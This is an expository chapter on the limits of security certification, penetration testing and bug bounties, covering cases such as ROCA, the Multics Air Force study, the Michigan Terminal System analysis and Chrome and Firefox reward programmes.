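The level 4 rating was accurate for what it covered, because nobody had defeated the tamper protection. But Anderson and Fuloria report in *Certification and Evaluation* that most of IBM's customers didn't know the rating applied only to the hardware, and that IBM made little effort to tell them. A wider evaluation might still have missed the flaw, because the employee uses only permitted commands, and a tester who checked them one at a time might have found nothing wrong.

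Vendors can also narrow an evaluation through its assumptions. Janovsky and colleagues mention a certified network camera whose certification report assumed that attackers could not connect a malicious device to the camera's local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the network connection, which is where most attackers would start.

### Two certified parts that didn't fit together

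The Athena IDProtect smartcard showed that certifying every part of a system doesn't guarantee that the parts are safe together. The card had certificates under both the Common Criteria and FIPS 140, and the cryptographic library it used had its own Common Criteria certificate.

The card produced digital signatures with an algorithm called ECDSA, which needs a fresh secret number for each signature. In 2019 researchers found a group of flaws they named Minerva: the time the card took to sign depended slightly on that number. By timing many signatures, an attacker could learn enough about the secret numbers to calculate the card's permanent private key. Another team found the same kind of leak, which they called TPM-Fail, in a certified chip of the type that stores keys in laptops.

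The library's security target described two versions of the relevant functions, a secure one and a fast one with no protection against attackers who measure what the chip is doing. The researchers think the card's developers probably used the fast version by mistake. If so, the library's evaluators did nothing wrong, but the card's evaluators could have caught the mistake by checking which version the card called or by timing some signatures.

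### ROCA and the limits of a laboratory's search

Infineon's security chips, which governments and companies used in identity cards, had passed evaluation at high assurance levels. In 2017 researchers showed that a flaw in how the chips generated keys, known as ROCA, made it feasible for an attacker to work out a private key from the matching public key. Here the evaluation laboratories could not use scope as an excuse, because key generation was one of the chips' main jobs.

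The chips used RSA, in which the public key contains the product of two very large prime numbers. Anyone who can recover the two primes can calculate the private key, but recovering them takes far too long to be practical if they were chosen at random. Infineon's software library generated primes that followed a pattern, which left an attacker with far fewer possibilities to try. The keys still worked, so a test that signed a message and verified the signature would have passed every time.

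Patel treats ROCA as evidence of what a limited search can miss. These evaluations included a vulnerability analysis meant to cover highly capable attackers, but the evaluators didn't think of this attack. Evaluators have to come up with each attack idea before testing it, and they work within a budget and a deadline, while academic researchers can spend as long as they like on one idea.

However, ROCA was simple to test for. Janovsky and colleagues note that anyone could recognise an affected chip from statistical patterns in its public keys. A laboratory could have generated a few thousand keys on a chip and checked them for anything unusual. Presumably nobody had put that on a list of tests, because nobody knew there was a pattern to look for.

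Other vendors had built on the chips and relied on their certificates. In composite evaluation, a laboratory evaluates the chip first, and later evaluations of products that contain it reuse the results. This avoids much repeated work, but any flaw the first laboratory missed passes into all the later products. Janovsky and colleagues (2024) found that 77 other certified products depended, directly or through a chain of components, on a single chip with the ROCA flaw, more than depended on any other certified product. Germany and the Netherlands limit the danger by requiring a fresh evaluation of the oldest certificate in such a chain every 18 months, though this helps only if the evaluators know of a new attack to try.

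Owners also had trouble finding out whether they were affected. In June 2017 an Austrian company reported the problem through an official European channel, naming two affected products and the vendor that built them, but not the chipmaker. Estonia's identity cards used a different chip with the same library, and the Estonian government didn't learn of the danger until early September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with those cards. Someone could have traced the connection through the public certificates and their supporting documents, but only if they already knew the flaw was in the library.

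### Patches and the certified version

A patch creates a version that the laboratory hasn't evaluated. A customer whose contract or regulator requires a certified product must therefore either install the patch and run an uncertified version, or keep the certified version with a flaw that attackers can read about. Patel thinks that some customers install the patch and others keep the certified version.

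The maintenance procedure is supposed to spare customers this choice. If a change is minor, the vendor can explain its effects in an impact analysis, and the scheme can issue a maintenance update without a new evaluation. To see how well this works, Janovsky and colleagues looked for products with a flaw that became public between the certificate and the next maintenance update. They read the 25 updates they found, and three things worried them:

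- One update fixed three vulnerabilities that had been public before the product was first certified, and it came three years after the certificate.
- Another dealt with a vulnerable feature by changing the manual, so that customers would leave the feature switched off.
- Several argued that the flaws lay outside the target of evaluation, and gave the reasons only in the impact analysis, which is confidential.

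Twenty-five updates are too few to show how common such problems are. Switching off a vulnerable feature may also be a good fix. The third item is harder to defend, because customers use the whole product and can't check the argument.

Schemes don't seem to withdraw certificates when flaws are found, either. The researchers found 43 certificates that had been valid for less than a year, which suggests that someone had ended them early. Only two of them were for products with a known vulnerability.

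It isn't obvious how to fix this within the existing model. The product has to stay unchanged for several months of testing, but customers are safer if the vendor changes it as soon as someone finds a flaw. In *Assurance and Sustainability*, Ross Anderson describes a wider shift in response, arguing that buyers now care less about what a laboratory found before the sale and more about how long, and how diligently, the vendor will keep patching. Murdoch and colleagues would keep certificates but reopen them whenever criminals learn a new technique. The certificates for the payment terminals they studied did expire, but usually after the vendor had stopped selling the product.

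### Payment terminals and a paperclip

Customers in UK shops insert their card and type their PIN into terminals called PIN entry devices. A criminal who captures both the PIN and the card details can copy the card's magnetic stripe and withdraw cash abroad. The protection profile for the terminals therefore required them to resist attempts to add a tapping device. According to Anderson and Fuloria, a successful attack on a single terminal was supposed to cost at least $25,000.

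Murdoch and colleagues describe how someone with access to an Ingenico i3300 card terminal could use a paperclip to steal card details and PINs. The terminal had a compartment at the back with room for a small recording device. The attacker could cut a hole in the case there and hook the paperclip onto a line that carried the data unencrypted. Criminals were already carrying out similar attacks when the researchers published theirs.

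The vendor advertised the terminal as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. The researchers couldn't find out which laboratory had done the work, and they were refused a copy of the report. It emerged that a licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal for APACS, the British banks' trade association, which ran its own approval scheme. No government body had reviewed the laboratory's work or issued a certificate. APACS called the terminals "Common Criteria evaluated". Few shopkeepers would distinguish that phrase from "certified", and even Patel refers to a certified device.

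GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that ran the national scheme, replied that the terminals weren't its responsibility because nobody had submitted them for certification. That was correct, but it let the banks keep using the scheme's name. The banks also relied on the terminals' approval in disputes with customers. If a customer complained of a withdrawal they hadn't made, the bank could argue that the system was secure, so the customer must have been dishonest or careless with the PIN.

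The case is therefore poor evidence about certified products, but better evidence of what can happen when a laboratory's client wants a product to pass and no outsider will see the report.

### Why buyers can't rely on the market

Economists have a standard explanation for why products like this sell. Anderson and Fuloria begin with George Akerlof's example of a town with 100 used cars for sale. Half are reliable and worth $2,000 each, and half are "lemons" worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which kind they have. A buyer who picks at random should pay no more than $1,500, the average value. But at that price the owners of reliable cars won't sell, so most of the cars left are lemons, and the price falls towards $1,000.

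Security products are similarly hard to judge. A bank that compares two payment terminals can see the price and the screen but not the unencrypted line inside the case. If it can't tell which is more secure, it has little reason to pay extra, so a vendor that spends money on security will lose sales to one that doesn't. An independent certificate is supposed to give buyers the missing information.

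Under the Common Criteria, the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, so a laboratory that asks awkward questions may not get the next contract. *Assurance and Sustainability* cites a model by the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole in which a vendor picks a certifier, the certifier studies the product and may demand changes, and customers then decide whether to buy. In most versions of the model, vendors go to a single certifier and resist pressure to improve the product. Competition between certifiers raises standards only in special conditions, such as when the certifiers care more about users than about vendors, as charities that certify products as sustainable might.

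Certification may also suffer from what economists call adverse selection, in which weak firms want a certificate more than strong ones do. A company with a good reputation can sell without a certificate, but a dishonest company may find buying one cheaper than behaving better.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, looked for adverse selection among websites. He studied TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals for websites to display. He assessed the sites' behavior with data from SiteAdvisor, a firm he advised as a board member. SiteAdvisor's programs gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. They also installed the software that sites offered and scanned it for spyware.

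| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with a TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Sites without one | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Edelman uses Bayes' rule to show that a seal should make a buyer more confident only if good sites are more likely than bad ones to have it. About 0.17% of the good sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of the bad ones, so a rational visitor who saw it should have become slightly more suspicious.

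The gap remained when Edelman controlled for the sites' popularity, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or asked for an email address. Using old membership lists, he also found that the share of untrustworthy members rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. He had predicted this rise on the theory that well-behaved early members give a seal a good reputation, which worse firms then exploit. But he judged all the sites by their recent behaviour, so the trend is evidence that worse firms joined later only if sites' behaviour didn't change much over time.

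TRUSTe (2006) had already rejected an earlier version of the finding. The company said that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's finding, because his data compare sites that earned a seal with sites that never had one. A better objection is that TRUSTe's rules concerned privacy, so a site could follow them and still send hundreds of emails a week. Edelman replies that visitors took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general. He also reports that TRUSTe had withdrawn only two seals in ten years.

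A stricter seal in the same study, from the Better Business Bureau, did better, with only 3 untrustworthy sites out of 287. That number is too small for the difference from other sites to be statistically significant, but there was no sign that the seal attracted bad firms. The Bureau required applicants to belong to a local branch and examined them in detail, while TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. The Bureau's checks were slow, however. It had issued 631 seals and had a backlog of applications, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

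The Common Criteria are closer to the Bureau's seal than to TRUSTe's. A TRUSTe seal cost at most $7,999 a year, whereas a Common Criteria evaluation costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and involves real tests. Anderson and Fuloria explain that a certificate works as a signal if good vendors can get it more cheaply than bad ones. This is at least partly true of the Common Criteria, since a vendor with a poor product has to pay for repairs and repeat tests. Edelman's figures show that adverse selection can affect a cheap seal, but they are weak evidence about an expensive one. To settle whether it affects the Common Criteria, someone would have to compare certified products with similar uncertified ones. Janovsky and colleagues compared the kinds of flaw in certified products with those in open-source software, but compared the number and severity of flaws only among certified products.

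### Attempts to correct the incentives

The governments that designed the Common Criteria knew that paid laboratories might become lenient, so they built in safeguards, including the power to withdraw a laboratory's licence. They have apparently never used that power. Murdoch and colleagues add that laboratories with high standards complain of losing business to more lenient ones, as the economic argument predicts.

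One reason may be that governments have interests of their own. In the late 1990s the French government wanted a European standard for digital tachographs, the devices that record how long lorry drivers have been at the wheel. British and German officials thought the French proposal was insecure. According to Anderson and Fuloria, the French wrote a protection profile to suit their own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. British officials could then object only by casting doubt on a laboratory they had licensed, and they let the proposal through.

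Government review of each evaluation is a stronger safeguard. Reviewers at a national scheme read the laboratory's report before the scheme decides whether to issue the certificate, and they sometimes insist on changes. In the case Patel found in public records, for example, the vendor had to expand its target of evaluation to satisfy a certifier. The British payment terminals did not go through this review. But the reviewers work mainly from the laboratory's documents, so they are more likely to notice a gap in the tests than a flaw the laboratory never thought to look for.

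A shared protection profile sets the same requirements for every product of a given type, such as firewalls, so a vendor can't leave out the difficult ones. But the committee that writes the profile often includes vendors. The makers of high-security locks had a similar arrangement. The American standards specified how long a lock should resist picking but didn't mention bumping, in which a burglar taps a specially cut key with a soft hammer. Most high-security locks on the market could easily be opened by such methods. Anderson and Fuloria conclude that the vendors had in effect written a test for the threats they could already handle.

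A profile can also be strict for the wrong reasons. In *Assurance and Sustainability*, Ross Anderson accuses smartcard makers of lobbying for a rule that developers must work on computers cut off from the internet. The rule is expensive for ordinary technology firms to follow, and he thinks the smartcard makers wanted to keep them out of the market. The British government had promoted shared profiles as a remedy for the scheme's problems, but by 2017 it had decided that the Common Criteria were neither necessary nor sufficient for security. It stopped certifying products in 2019.

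The most direct way to remove the conflict of interest is for the buyer to do the testing, as the US government did under the Orange Book. But these evaluations were so slow that buyers had to choose between an evaluated system and a modern one, and a vendor needed a government sponsor before the National Security Agency would start. Private laboratories were supposed to solve these problems. Their evaluations still take months or years, but far more products are now evaluated.

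Anderson and Fuloria proposed giving control of the evaluation to whoever loses money when a product fails. They were writing about the equipment that runs power stations and factories. The owners of these plants pay for any damage and know enough to question a laboratory. Shoppers who type their PIN into a terminal are in no position to do that, so the proposal would do little for them.

The incentive argument is persuasive, and the payment terminals and tachographs fit it well, but nobody has measured how many flaws laboratories miss because vendors pay them. Better incentives wouldn't have brought the IBM 4758's software within the scope of its evaluation without a change in the rules. They might have led evaluators to spend more time on Infineon's chips, but the evaluators might still not have thought to look for patterns in the keys.

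### When the standard itself is weak

In all these cases, someone had built or used a product badly, and a different product could have avoided the problem. An error in a published standard is worse, because every product that follows the standard correctly contains it.

Evaluators check that a product's cryptography matches the standard. *Assurance and Sustainability* notes that the Common Criteria explicitly excluded judging whether the algorithms themselves are any good. Comparing a product's output with the correct answers catches programming mistakes very well, but a product that uses a mathematically weak algorithm will still give the correct answers, and an attacker will be able to exploit that output.

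On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses of this kind. While testing unreleased AI models, researchers at the two companies had separately found flaws in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws have always been there, but they don't affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they are moving their own systems to the newer standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

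They haven't named the algorithms or published their methods, so outsiders can't yet work out which certified products are affected or how badly. The algorithms' names matter little for understanding the limits of conformance testing. Any product that implements one of them correctly has the weakness, and every laboratory that checked its output against the standard was right to pass it. Choosing a more careful vendor would have protected users from ROCA but not from this weakness, so they have to replace the algorithm.

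Cryptographers test whether an algorithm is sound by publishing the design and inviting others to attack it, and have never relied on conformance tests for this. They come to trust the algorithm if many capable people try for years to break it and fail. The attacks can come before anyone depends on the algorithm. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed method for signing documents so that quantum computers can't forge the signatures. It also described a better attack on a deliberately shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. Neither result affected any system in use. The weaknesses announced in December were in algorithms that people already relied on, and earlier attackers had either missed them or kept quiet.

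## How penetration testing works and what it finds

Penetration testers usually get a few weeks to attack a whole system, including its software, its hardware and the habits of the people who run it, whereas cryptographers can spend years attacking one algorithm. Testers can't try everything, so much of their skill lies in deciding where to look.

### The flaw hypothesis method

Weissman developed a method for this, called the flaw hypothesis method, in the early 1970s. It grew out of attacks that System Development Corporation, an American software company, carried out on its clients' computers with their permission. Universities still teach it. UC Davis' *ECS 235A, Computer and Information Security* (2025), a set of lecture slides, divides it into five steps:

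1. The testers study the system. They read the manuals, the design documents and the code if they can get it, and they learn how the operators run the machine from day to day.
2. They list the flaws they suspect. They might start from flaws in similar systems, or from places where two parts of the design don't quite agree.
3. They test their suspicions.
4. They ask whether each confirmed flaw is one of a family, and look for its relatives.
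5. Someone repairs the flaws. This is usually the system's owner, so many versions of the method leave the step out.

A good list of suspected flaws is too long to test in full, so testers rank it first. The ATIS glossary entry *flaw hypothesis methodology* bases the ranking on how likely a flaw is to exist, how easy it would be to exploit, and how much control it would give an attacker. An unlikely flaw that would give control of the whole machine may therefore rank above a nearly certain one that would reveal only the names of the printers. Testers then check each suspected flaw against the code and documents before trying it on a live machine.

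*Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems* (Abbott, Chin and colleagues, 1976) describes a flaw in several time-sharing systems of the period, chosen partly because it was fairly harmless. A team using Weissman's method might have found it as follows.

The team studies how the operating system keeps track of memory. A housekeeping routine and an interrupt handler share this job. The routine cleans up when a program ends, and the handler takes over when a device such as a tape drive finishes its work. The team suspects that each might rely on the other for some of the cleanup, so it asks what happens if a program requests data from a tape and then ends before the data arrives.

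On paper, the housekeeper leaves the program's memory marked as occupied because data is still on its way. When the tape finishes, the interrupt handler deletes the request but doesn't mark the memory as free. A short test program confirms this. The memory stays assigned to a program that no longer exists, and nobody can use it until the operator restarts the computer.

The team then generalises the flaw. The argument doesn't depend on tape, so a disk should work just as well. Any system in which two events can happen in either order might lose track of a resource in a similar way, and Abbott and colleagues did find the flaw in operating systems for different manufacturers' machines. The general repair is to have the system search periodically for memory that no running program owns, and systems that already did this were immune.

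The flaw's seriousness depends on the site. A laboratory might lose an hour's work, while a computer that controls equipment in real time might miss a deadline. Abbott and colleagues add that an attacker could force a restart to distract the operator from something worse.

### A modern engagement

Suppose the shop with the weak password-reset page hires a testing firm. The firm first gets written permission, because breaking into a computer without it is a crime in most countries. The two companies then agree on rules of engagement, which state what the testers may attack, how and when, and whom to call if something breaks. *Vulnerability Analysis*, a set of slides for the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, describes several published frameworks for such tests, one of which begins with a planning step that settles the contract, the legal basis and the goals.

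The shop puts its website and staff network in scope. It leaves out the servers of the company that handles its card payments, since it can't authorise an attack on another company's computers. It also forbids the testers from tricking staff into revealing passwords, perhaps because the last such test upset people.

The shop must also decide how much to tell the testers. UC Davis' *Lecture 23* (2026) lists three starting points: the testers may know nothing about the system, know it but have no account, or know it and have an ordinary user's account. A test that starts from nothing looks more like an attack by a stranger, but the testers may spend half their time learning things that a patient criminal would already know. If the shop gives them documents and an account, they can spend that time finding flaws.

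The firm has two weeks, so its testers use software for the repetitive work. A machine on a network has 65,535 numbered ports at which a program might be listening, and the Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Vulnerability Analysis* points out that nobody has time to try them all by hand. A scanner lists the open ports, and the testers focus on work that needs judgement, such as noticing that the reset page never locks.

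At the end, the testers write a report that describes each flaw, how to reproduce it, how serious it is and how to fix it. UC Davis teaches that the value of a penetration study comes from its documentation and conclusions, including whether the flaws are isolated or endemic, rather than from whether the testers got in. A few weeks later, the testing firm repeats the attacks that worked, so the retest follows a fixed protocol, unlike the original test.

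### The Multics study

The best-documented early penetration test is an attack on Multics, an operating system designed at MIT from 1965 and sold by Honeywell. Multics was meant to let many people share one large computer, and its designers, unusually, had made security a goal from the start.

The US Air Force wanted Multics for a computer centre in the Pentagon, where some users had secret clearances and others top secret. The alternative was a separate computer for each level. The Anderson report put the extra cost of such arrangements at perhaps $100 million a year for the Air Force alone. The Air Force offered Honeywell a research project to improve Multics's security, but Honeywell declined because it thought the system was secure enough. Two Air Force officers then set out to show that it wasn't. They did most of the work between March 1972 and June 1973 and published it in *Multics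 Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974).

Their rules of engagement were similar to those used today. According to Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, which looks back on the study and reprints it, the Air Force bought time on MIT's Multics machine under a contract that mentioned security testing. The officers used no privileged accounts. Both had worked on Multics as students, but any user at MIT could read its source code. They agreed to do no real harm, kept their notes in a safe approved for top secret papers, and delayed publication until Honeywell had repaired the flaws they described. Otherwise they tried to behave like spies, practising each attack on another Multics machine at an Air Force laboratory so that a crash at MIT wouldn't give them away.

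The officers had less than half of one person's time for the study, so they aimed to find just one flaw in each of hardware, software and procedures.

The officers also wrote a program called the subverter to measure how often a worn or faulty hardware component would let a forbidden action through. It was much like the program the Ware report had recommended for every computer. About once a minute it tried something the processor should refuse, such as writing to memory it had permission only to read. It ran for 1,100 hours over a year and made roughly 69,000 attempts, spread over 22 tests, and no component failure let a forbidden action through in that time.

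But while experimenting with the subverter, the officers noticed that one odd arrangement of instructions made the processor skip its permission check. Honeywell's engineers had introduced the mistake when they modified MIT's machine, and had then copied the modification to every other site. The subverter was mainly meant to measure random failures, but it exposed this design error because the officers had included some complicated, rarely used instructions that they had learned from experience to distrust.

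Karger and Schell found three software flaws, one of them by guessing that an audit had missed something. The designers of Multics had originally locked one of the processor's registers so that user programs couldn't change it, and parts of the operating system relied on the lock. The designers later removed the lock to make work easier for people writing programming languages, and started an audit to find all the code that had relied on it. Nobody ever finished the audit, and Karger and Schell identified a flaw in about half an hour.

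Once the officers had broken the software's protections, they could defeat the procedural ones too. They changed the system's record of their identity, which let them act as an administrator while the list of current users still showed their own names. They reset the dates that staff used to spot tampering with files. They also read the password file, although they thought it hardly worth stealing, since anyone who could reach it could already reach everything else. Multics stored its passwords in scrambled form, and the Air Force team broke the scrambling. In *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security*, Van Vleck, the programmer responsible, recalls the team handing him his own password on a slip of paper in a Honeywell conference room.

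Karger and Schell estimated what each attack had cost:

| What the team did | Hours to identify the weakness | Total hours | Computer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the hardware skip its permission check | 60 | 73 | $280 |
| Gave the system an address that changed after the system had checked it | 1 | 30 | $330 |
| Jumped into the middle of privileged code | 0.5 | 2.5 | $20 |
| Exploited the unlocked register | 0.5 | 88.5 | $550 |
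| Forged a user's identity | 5 | 15 | $120 |
| Planted hidden code | 5 | 18 | $80 |
| Read the password file | 1 | 30 | $180 |
| Total | 73 | 257 | $1,560 |

The total is between six and seven weeks of full-time work, not counting the time spent writing the subverter and breaking the password scrambling. The officers kept no exact records of their time, but they thought the figures were, if anything, too high. They identified everything in the table except the hardware flaw in 13 hours, and spent more than half of the total making the attacks convenient to use. They judged that a recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience of programming Multics could have done all of the work.

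### The trap door that reached the Pentagon

Karger and Schell thought a professional spy would plant a trap door rather than rely on an accidental flaw that someone could fix. A trap door is hidden code that lets in anyone who knows how to trigger it. They planted one in MIT's master copy of the operating system, where it did nothing unless a program supplied a secret 72-bit key. They told Honeywell about the study in the spring of 1973, and Honeywell removed the code before it could spread to other sites.

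The officers tried again with the software for Honeywell's next machine, the 6180. This time the change was harmless, and they would have had to alter one more instruction to make it a real trap door. Honeywell's quality checks missed the change, and the company shipped the software to its customers. The officers confirmed that their change had reached the basement of the Pentagon.

The 1974 report contained a hint about the change, but nobody found the change for about another year. General Motors, which also ran Multics, was carrying out a security audit when the altered routine returned a strange error. In Multicians' *General Motors Corporation, Detroit MI*, Harry Quackenboss, who was working at the site, remembers the developers telephoning to ask him to try a certain command and then telling him about the change. Honeywell and General Motors had to work out how to tell the other customers.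 Van Vleck writes that nobody ever discovered a back door in a 6180. Both of the other accounts contradict him, unless he is leaving this one out because it was harmless.

The study also persuaded Honeywell to make improvements it had earlier declined. In September 1973 the officers made an unauthorised message appear on the operator's console at the company's plant in Phoenix. They used a new flaw in the 6180 that had taken them less than five hours to find and exploit. Honeywell did not identify the cause until the following March. It then made the improvements and included them in the standard product for all customers. It also issued a press release stating that the Air Force had found some problems, that they were all fixed, and that the Air Force now "certified" Multics, which Karger and Schell say was false.

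In 1985 the improved Multics earned a B2 rating under the Orange Book. The rating is weaker evidence of success than it sounds, because the Orange Book had used the Multics improvements as its main example in defining B2.

### A class of students attacks its own university

The officers were specialists who knew their target well. *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, by Hebbard, Grosso and colleagues, describes how beginners used the same method. The system ran the University of Michigan's main computer, which had about 25,000 user accounts. The computing centre invited a graduate class to attack it, and its staff gave the students lectures, manuals and the system's full code. The twelve students had one semester and no formal experience of penetration testing.

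The students divided the system among three groups and kept a written record of every flaw they suspected, including those that turned out not to exist. Early on, they found a flaw in how the system checked requests from user programs. A program would give the system a list of addresses where the system should store its results. The system checked that every address was in the user's own area of memory and then began storing. But the list was also in that area, so the program could make the system store the first result on top of the second address. The system then stored the second result wherever the attacker wanted, without checking the new address.

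At first the students didn't realise how useful this was to an attacker. They later worked out that he could use it to change the record of his own privileges, and that everything else depended on that record. Changing one particular bit would switch off the protection completely. After that they stopped looking at parts of the system that an attacker could reach only with these privileges, because he would already have defeated the protection. They considered this analysis of dependencies the most important part of the study.

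The Michigan flaw closely resembles one in Multics, where an address also changed between the check and its use. Two teams found the same kind of mistake in unrelated systems, which is some evidence that the method's fourth step, generalising, is worthwhile.

Hebbard and colleagues concluded that the system gave its users "excellent security" because they had found only a few critical flaws, the file system had withstood all their direct attacks, and an attacker would need to know the system intimately. But they also reported finding flaws at an increasing rate until the semester ended, so the students had probably missed many.

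### What a penetration test misses

A team finds the kinds of flaws it knows how to look for. The Anderson report had already criticized penetration testing because its results depended on who was on the team. Schell (1979) reported in *Computer Security* that new attackers tended to find new holes after earlier teams had found all they could.

Testers also stay inside an agreed scope that doesn't bind criminals. The Michigan students couldn't enter the building, trick the staff or exploit administrative procedures. Karger and Schell left out physical security, although they knew the machine room wasn't secure and the communication lines weren't encrypted. They also didn't examine how Multics handled input and output, or its administrative interfaces. Exclusions like these are often sensible, but the system's owner may forget them by the time she reads the report.

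Planted flaws are even harder to find. The first Multics trap door opened only for a 72-bit key. Trying all 2<sup>72</sup> possible keys at a billion per second would take about 150,000 years, and a tester wouldn't even know there was a key to guess. Karger and Schell therefore call such tests "utterly useless" against malicious code with a secret trigger.

That is true of testers who only use the system from outside. Someone who reads the code might notice the trap door, so the officers hid their changes in the compiled program, the version that the machine runs, and left the source code looking normal. A suspicious customer could still get a clean copy by compiling the source again. The 1974 report suggested that an attacker could prevent this by altering the compiler, the program that turns source code into the compiled version. The altered compiler would insert the trap door each time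 it compiled the operating system, and would insert its own alteration each time it compiled a new version of itself. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, later built such a compiler. General Motors found the Multics change only because the altered routine misbehaved, and a more careful spy might not have made that mistake.

Karger and Schell shared the Anderson report's view that a penetration team's failure to find flaws proves little. In 2002 they were alarmed that organisations still treated a test by friendly hackers as enough to show that a system was secure. They mentioned a Florida county where officials wanted students to test voting machines this way.

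### Schell's case against attack and repair

In his 1979 article, Schell wrote that the Air Force was in a sense lucky that its computers were so easy to break into. He thought the greater danger would come when a team failed to break in, because people would then take the failure as proof of security.

Schell argued that an owner could keep fixing the holes that penetration testers found, and testing again, indefinitely without getting a secure system. Holes come from honest oversights in difficult designs, so the repairs are likely to contain oversights too. He says that the flaw his team used against Honeywell's new machine came from changes the company had made to correct earlier flaws. An attacker can practise on a similar computer until his attack works, and even junior professionals had succeeded whenever someone assigned them to break in. Testing every possible program would show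 whether a system is secure, but it would take longer than the remaining life of the sun.

His best example is GCOS, an operating system that the Pentagon used for secret work. A team he belonged to broke into it. An intelligence organisation then spent a great deal of effort fixing essentially the same system, and the team got round the fixes. Later the military chose GCOS for a major command system, and advocates promised it would be secure because the contract required it. Another team found so many deep flaws that the evaluators concluded nobody could make it secure.

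These cases are persuasive evidence about systems whose designers had paid little attention to security. But Schell picked them from his own experience, and he says readers shouldn't use them to judge which flaws are common. He was also arguing for an alternative called the security kernel, a working version of the small access-checking component that the Anderson report had proposed. The kernel's designers first write a mathematical model of the access rules and prove that no program obeying the model can leak secrets. Evaluators then only have to check that the kernel follows the model, instead of imagining every possible attack.

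The Air Force had cancelled its kernel programme in 1976, and Multics never got a kernel. Other developers built kernels that met the Orange Book's highest standard, so the idea was workable, but most vendors ignored it. They said customers wouldn't pay for such a kernel, while customers said nobody had offered them one.

The Multics study describes a flaw that proofs about the kernel's software would not have revealed. A kernel relies on the processor to check permissions, and for some time MIT's processor skipped the check if a program arranged its instructions in a certain way. To catch this, the evaluators would have had to verify the hardware as well, including every later modification by an engineer on site. The officers found the flaw by attacking the machine.

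Penetration testing also persuaded Honeywell to improve the security of Multics after arguments for better design had failed. Honeywell had turned down an offer to improve it, and accepted only after seeing its own system broken into. Weissman lists "shock therapy" for sceptical managers among the method's uses. Van Vleck also credits the attack with leading to hardware in the 6180 that checked addresses automatically. The dates make this doubtful, since the 1974 report cites a 1972 description of that hardware and says that the officers identified the address flaw in February 1973. But the improvements that Honeywell made at the Air Force's request did follow from the study, which the Air Force had commissioned for that purpose.

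Schell's objection applies most strongly to owners who treat the testers' report as a list of repairs. The Michigan students similarly argued that correcting one instance of a flaw does little for security if the flaw belongs to a family. After finding the address trick in one routine, they checked the others, found the same mistake in several, and traced it to the practice of checking addresses before the system had finished changing them.

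## How bug bounties work and what they find

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws, so new people can keep looking for as long as the offer is open. An organization that hires one testing firm for two weeks gets only one team, and, as Schell noticed, the next team would probably find other flaws.

### From report to payment

Suppose the shop with the weak password-reset page starts a bounty. It publishes a policy that lists which websites and apps are in scope, which methods are forbidden (such as reading real customers' records), and what it will pay. The testing firm needed written permission before it could attack the shop, but the bounty policy gives legal permission in advance to anyone who follows its rules. Someone who tests the card-payment company's servers, which are out of scope, loses both the reward and the legal protection.

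A bug hunter, someone who looks for flaws in the hope of a reward, discovers that the reset page never locks. She privately sends the shop the steps to reproduce the attack. An employee then triages the report by checking that the flaw is real, in scope and new, and deciding how serious it is. Programmes usually pay only the first person to report a flaw, so a second hunter who spent a week on the same page may get nothing.

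The reward depends on how severe the flaw is. The shop might pay $100 for a page that reveals who has an account and $5,000 for a way into any account. Some vendors also pay more for flaws in their most important products. Google sorted its open-source projects into tiers and offered significantly higher rewards for the "flagship" tier.

The shop repairs the page and may then let the hunter publish what she found. Publication matters more for software that people install themselves, because users need to know to update it. The vendor or project usually issues an advisory with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a shared public list.

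Many organisations pay a platform such as HackerOne to recruit hunters and sort their reports. HackerOne also ran the Internet Bug Bounty, a pooled fund for flaws in free software that many companies depend on. Under the fund's rules (HackerOne, 2026), hunters first had to report a flaw to the project's maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after the code. They could claim a reward only after the maintainers had fixed the flaw and published an advisory. The hunter got 80% of the reward and the project got 20%.

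### Paying for flaws instead of time

The testing firm charges the same fee whether it finds ten flaws or none. Bounty hunters are paid only when they find flaws, so a bounty costs the shop little when there is little to find. It also brings in people the shop would never have hired, such as a student who knows one unusual trick with password resets and nothing else about security.

But hunters choose where to look, and they have good reason to pick places where they expect to find something quickly, before anyone else does. A testing firm that has agreed to examine the whole site will also test the less promising pages, and its report can list the attacks that failed. Hunters seldom report failures, so the shop can't distinguish a page that fifty people have attacked without success from one that nobody has opened.

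### The Chrome and Firefox programmes

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of rewards for flaws in the web browsers Chrome and Firefox. Google paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties for Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 in 190 bounties for Firefox. The rewarded reports accounted for 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

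Both programmes were cheap, each costing about as much as one developer on a browser security team, according to the researchers' estimate quoted in Network Computing. But the rewards were only part of the cost, because the vendors' staff also had to read the reports, including those that earned nothing. The vendors might also have found some of the flaws later in their own testing.

Mozilla paid a flat $3,000 per flaw, while Google paid between $500 and $10,000, with an average of a little over $1,000. Infopackets' *Google, Mozilla Save Cash with Bug Bounty Programs* attributes the greater popularity of Google's programme to the chance of a large reward. If that is right, it partly explains why Google got more than twice as many flaws for the same money. But the two browsers also differed in their code and number of users, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the payment schemes.

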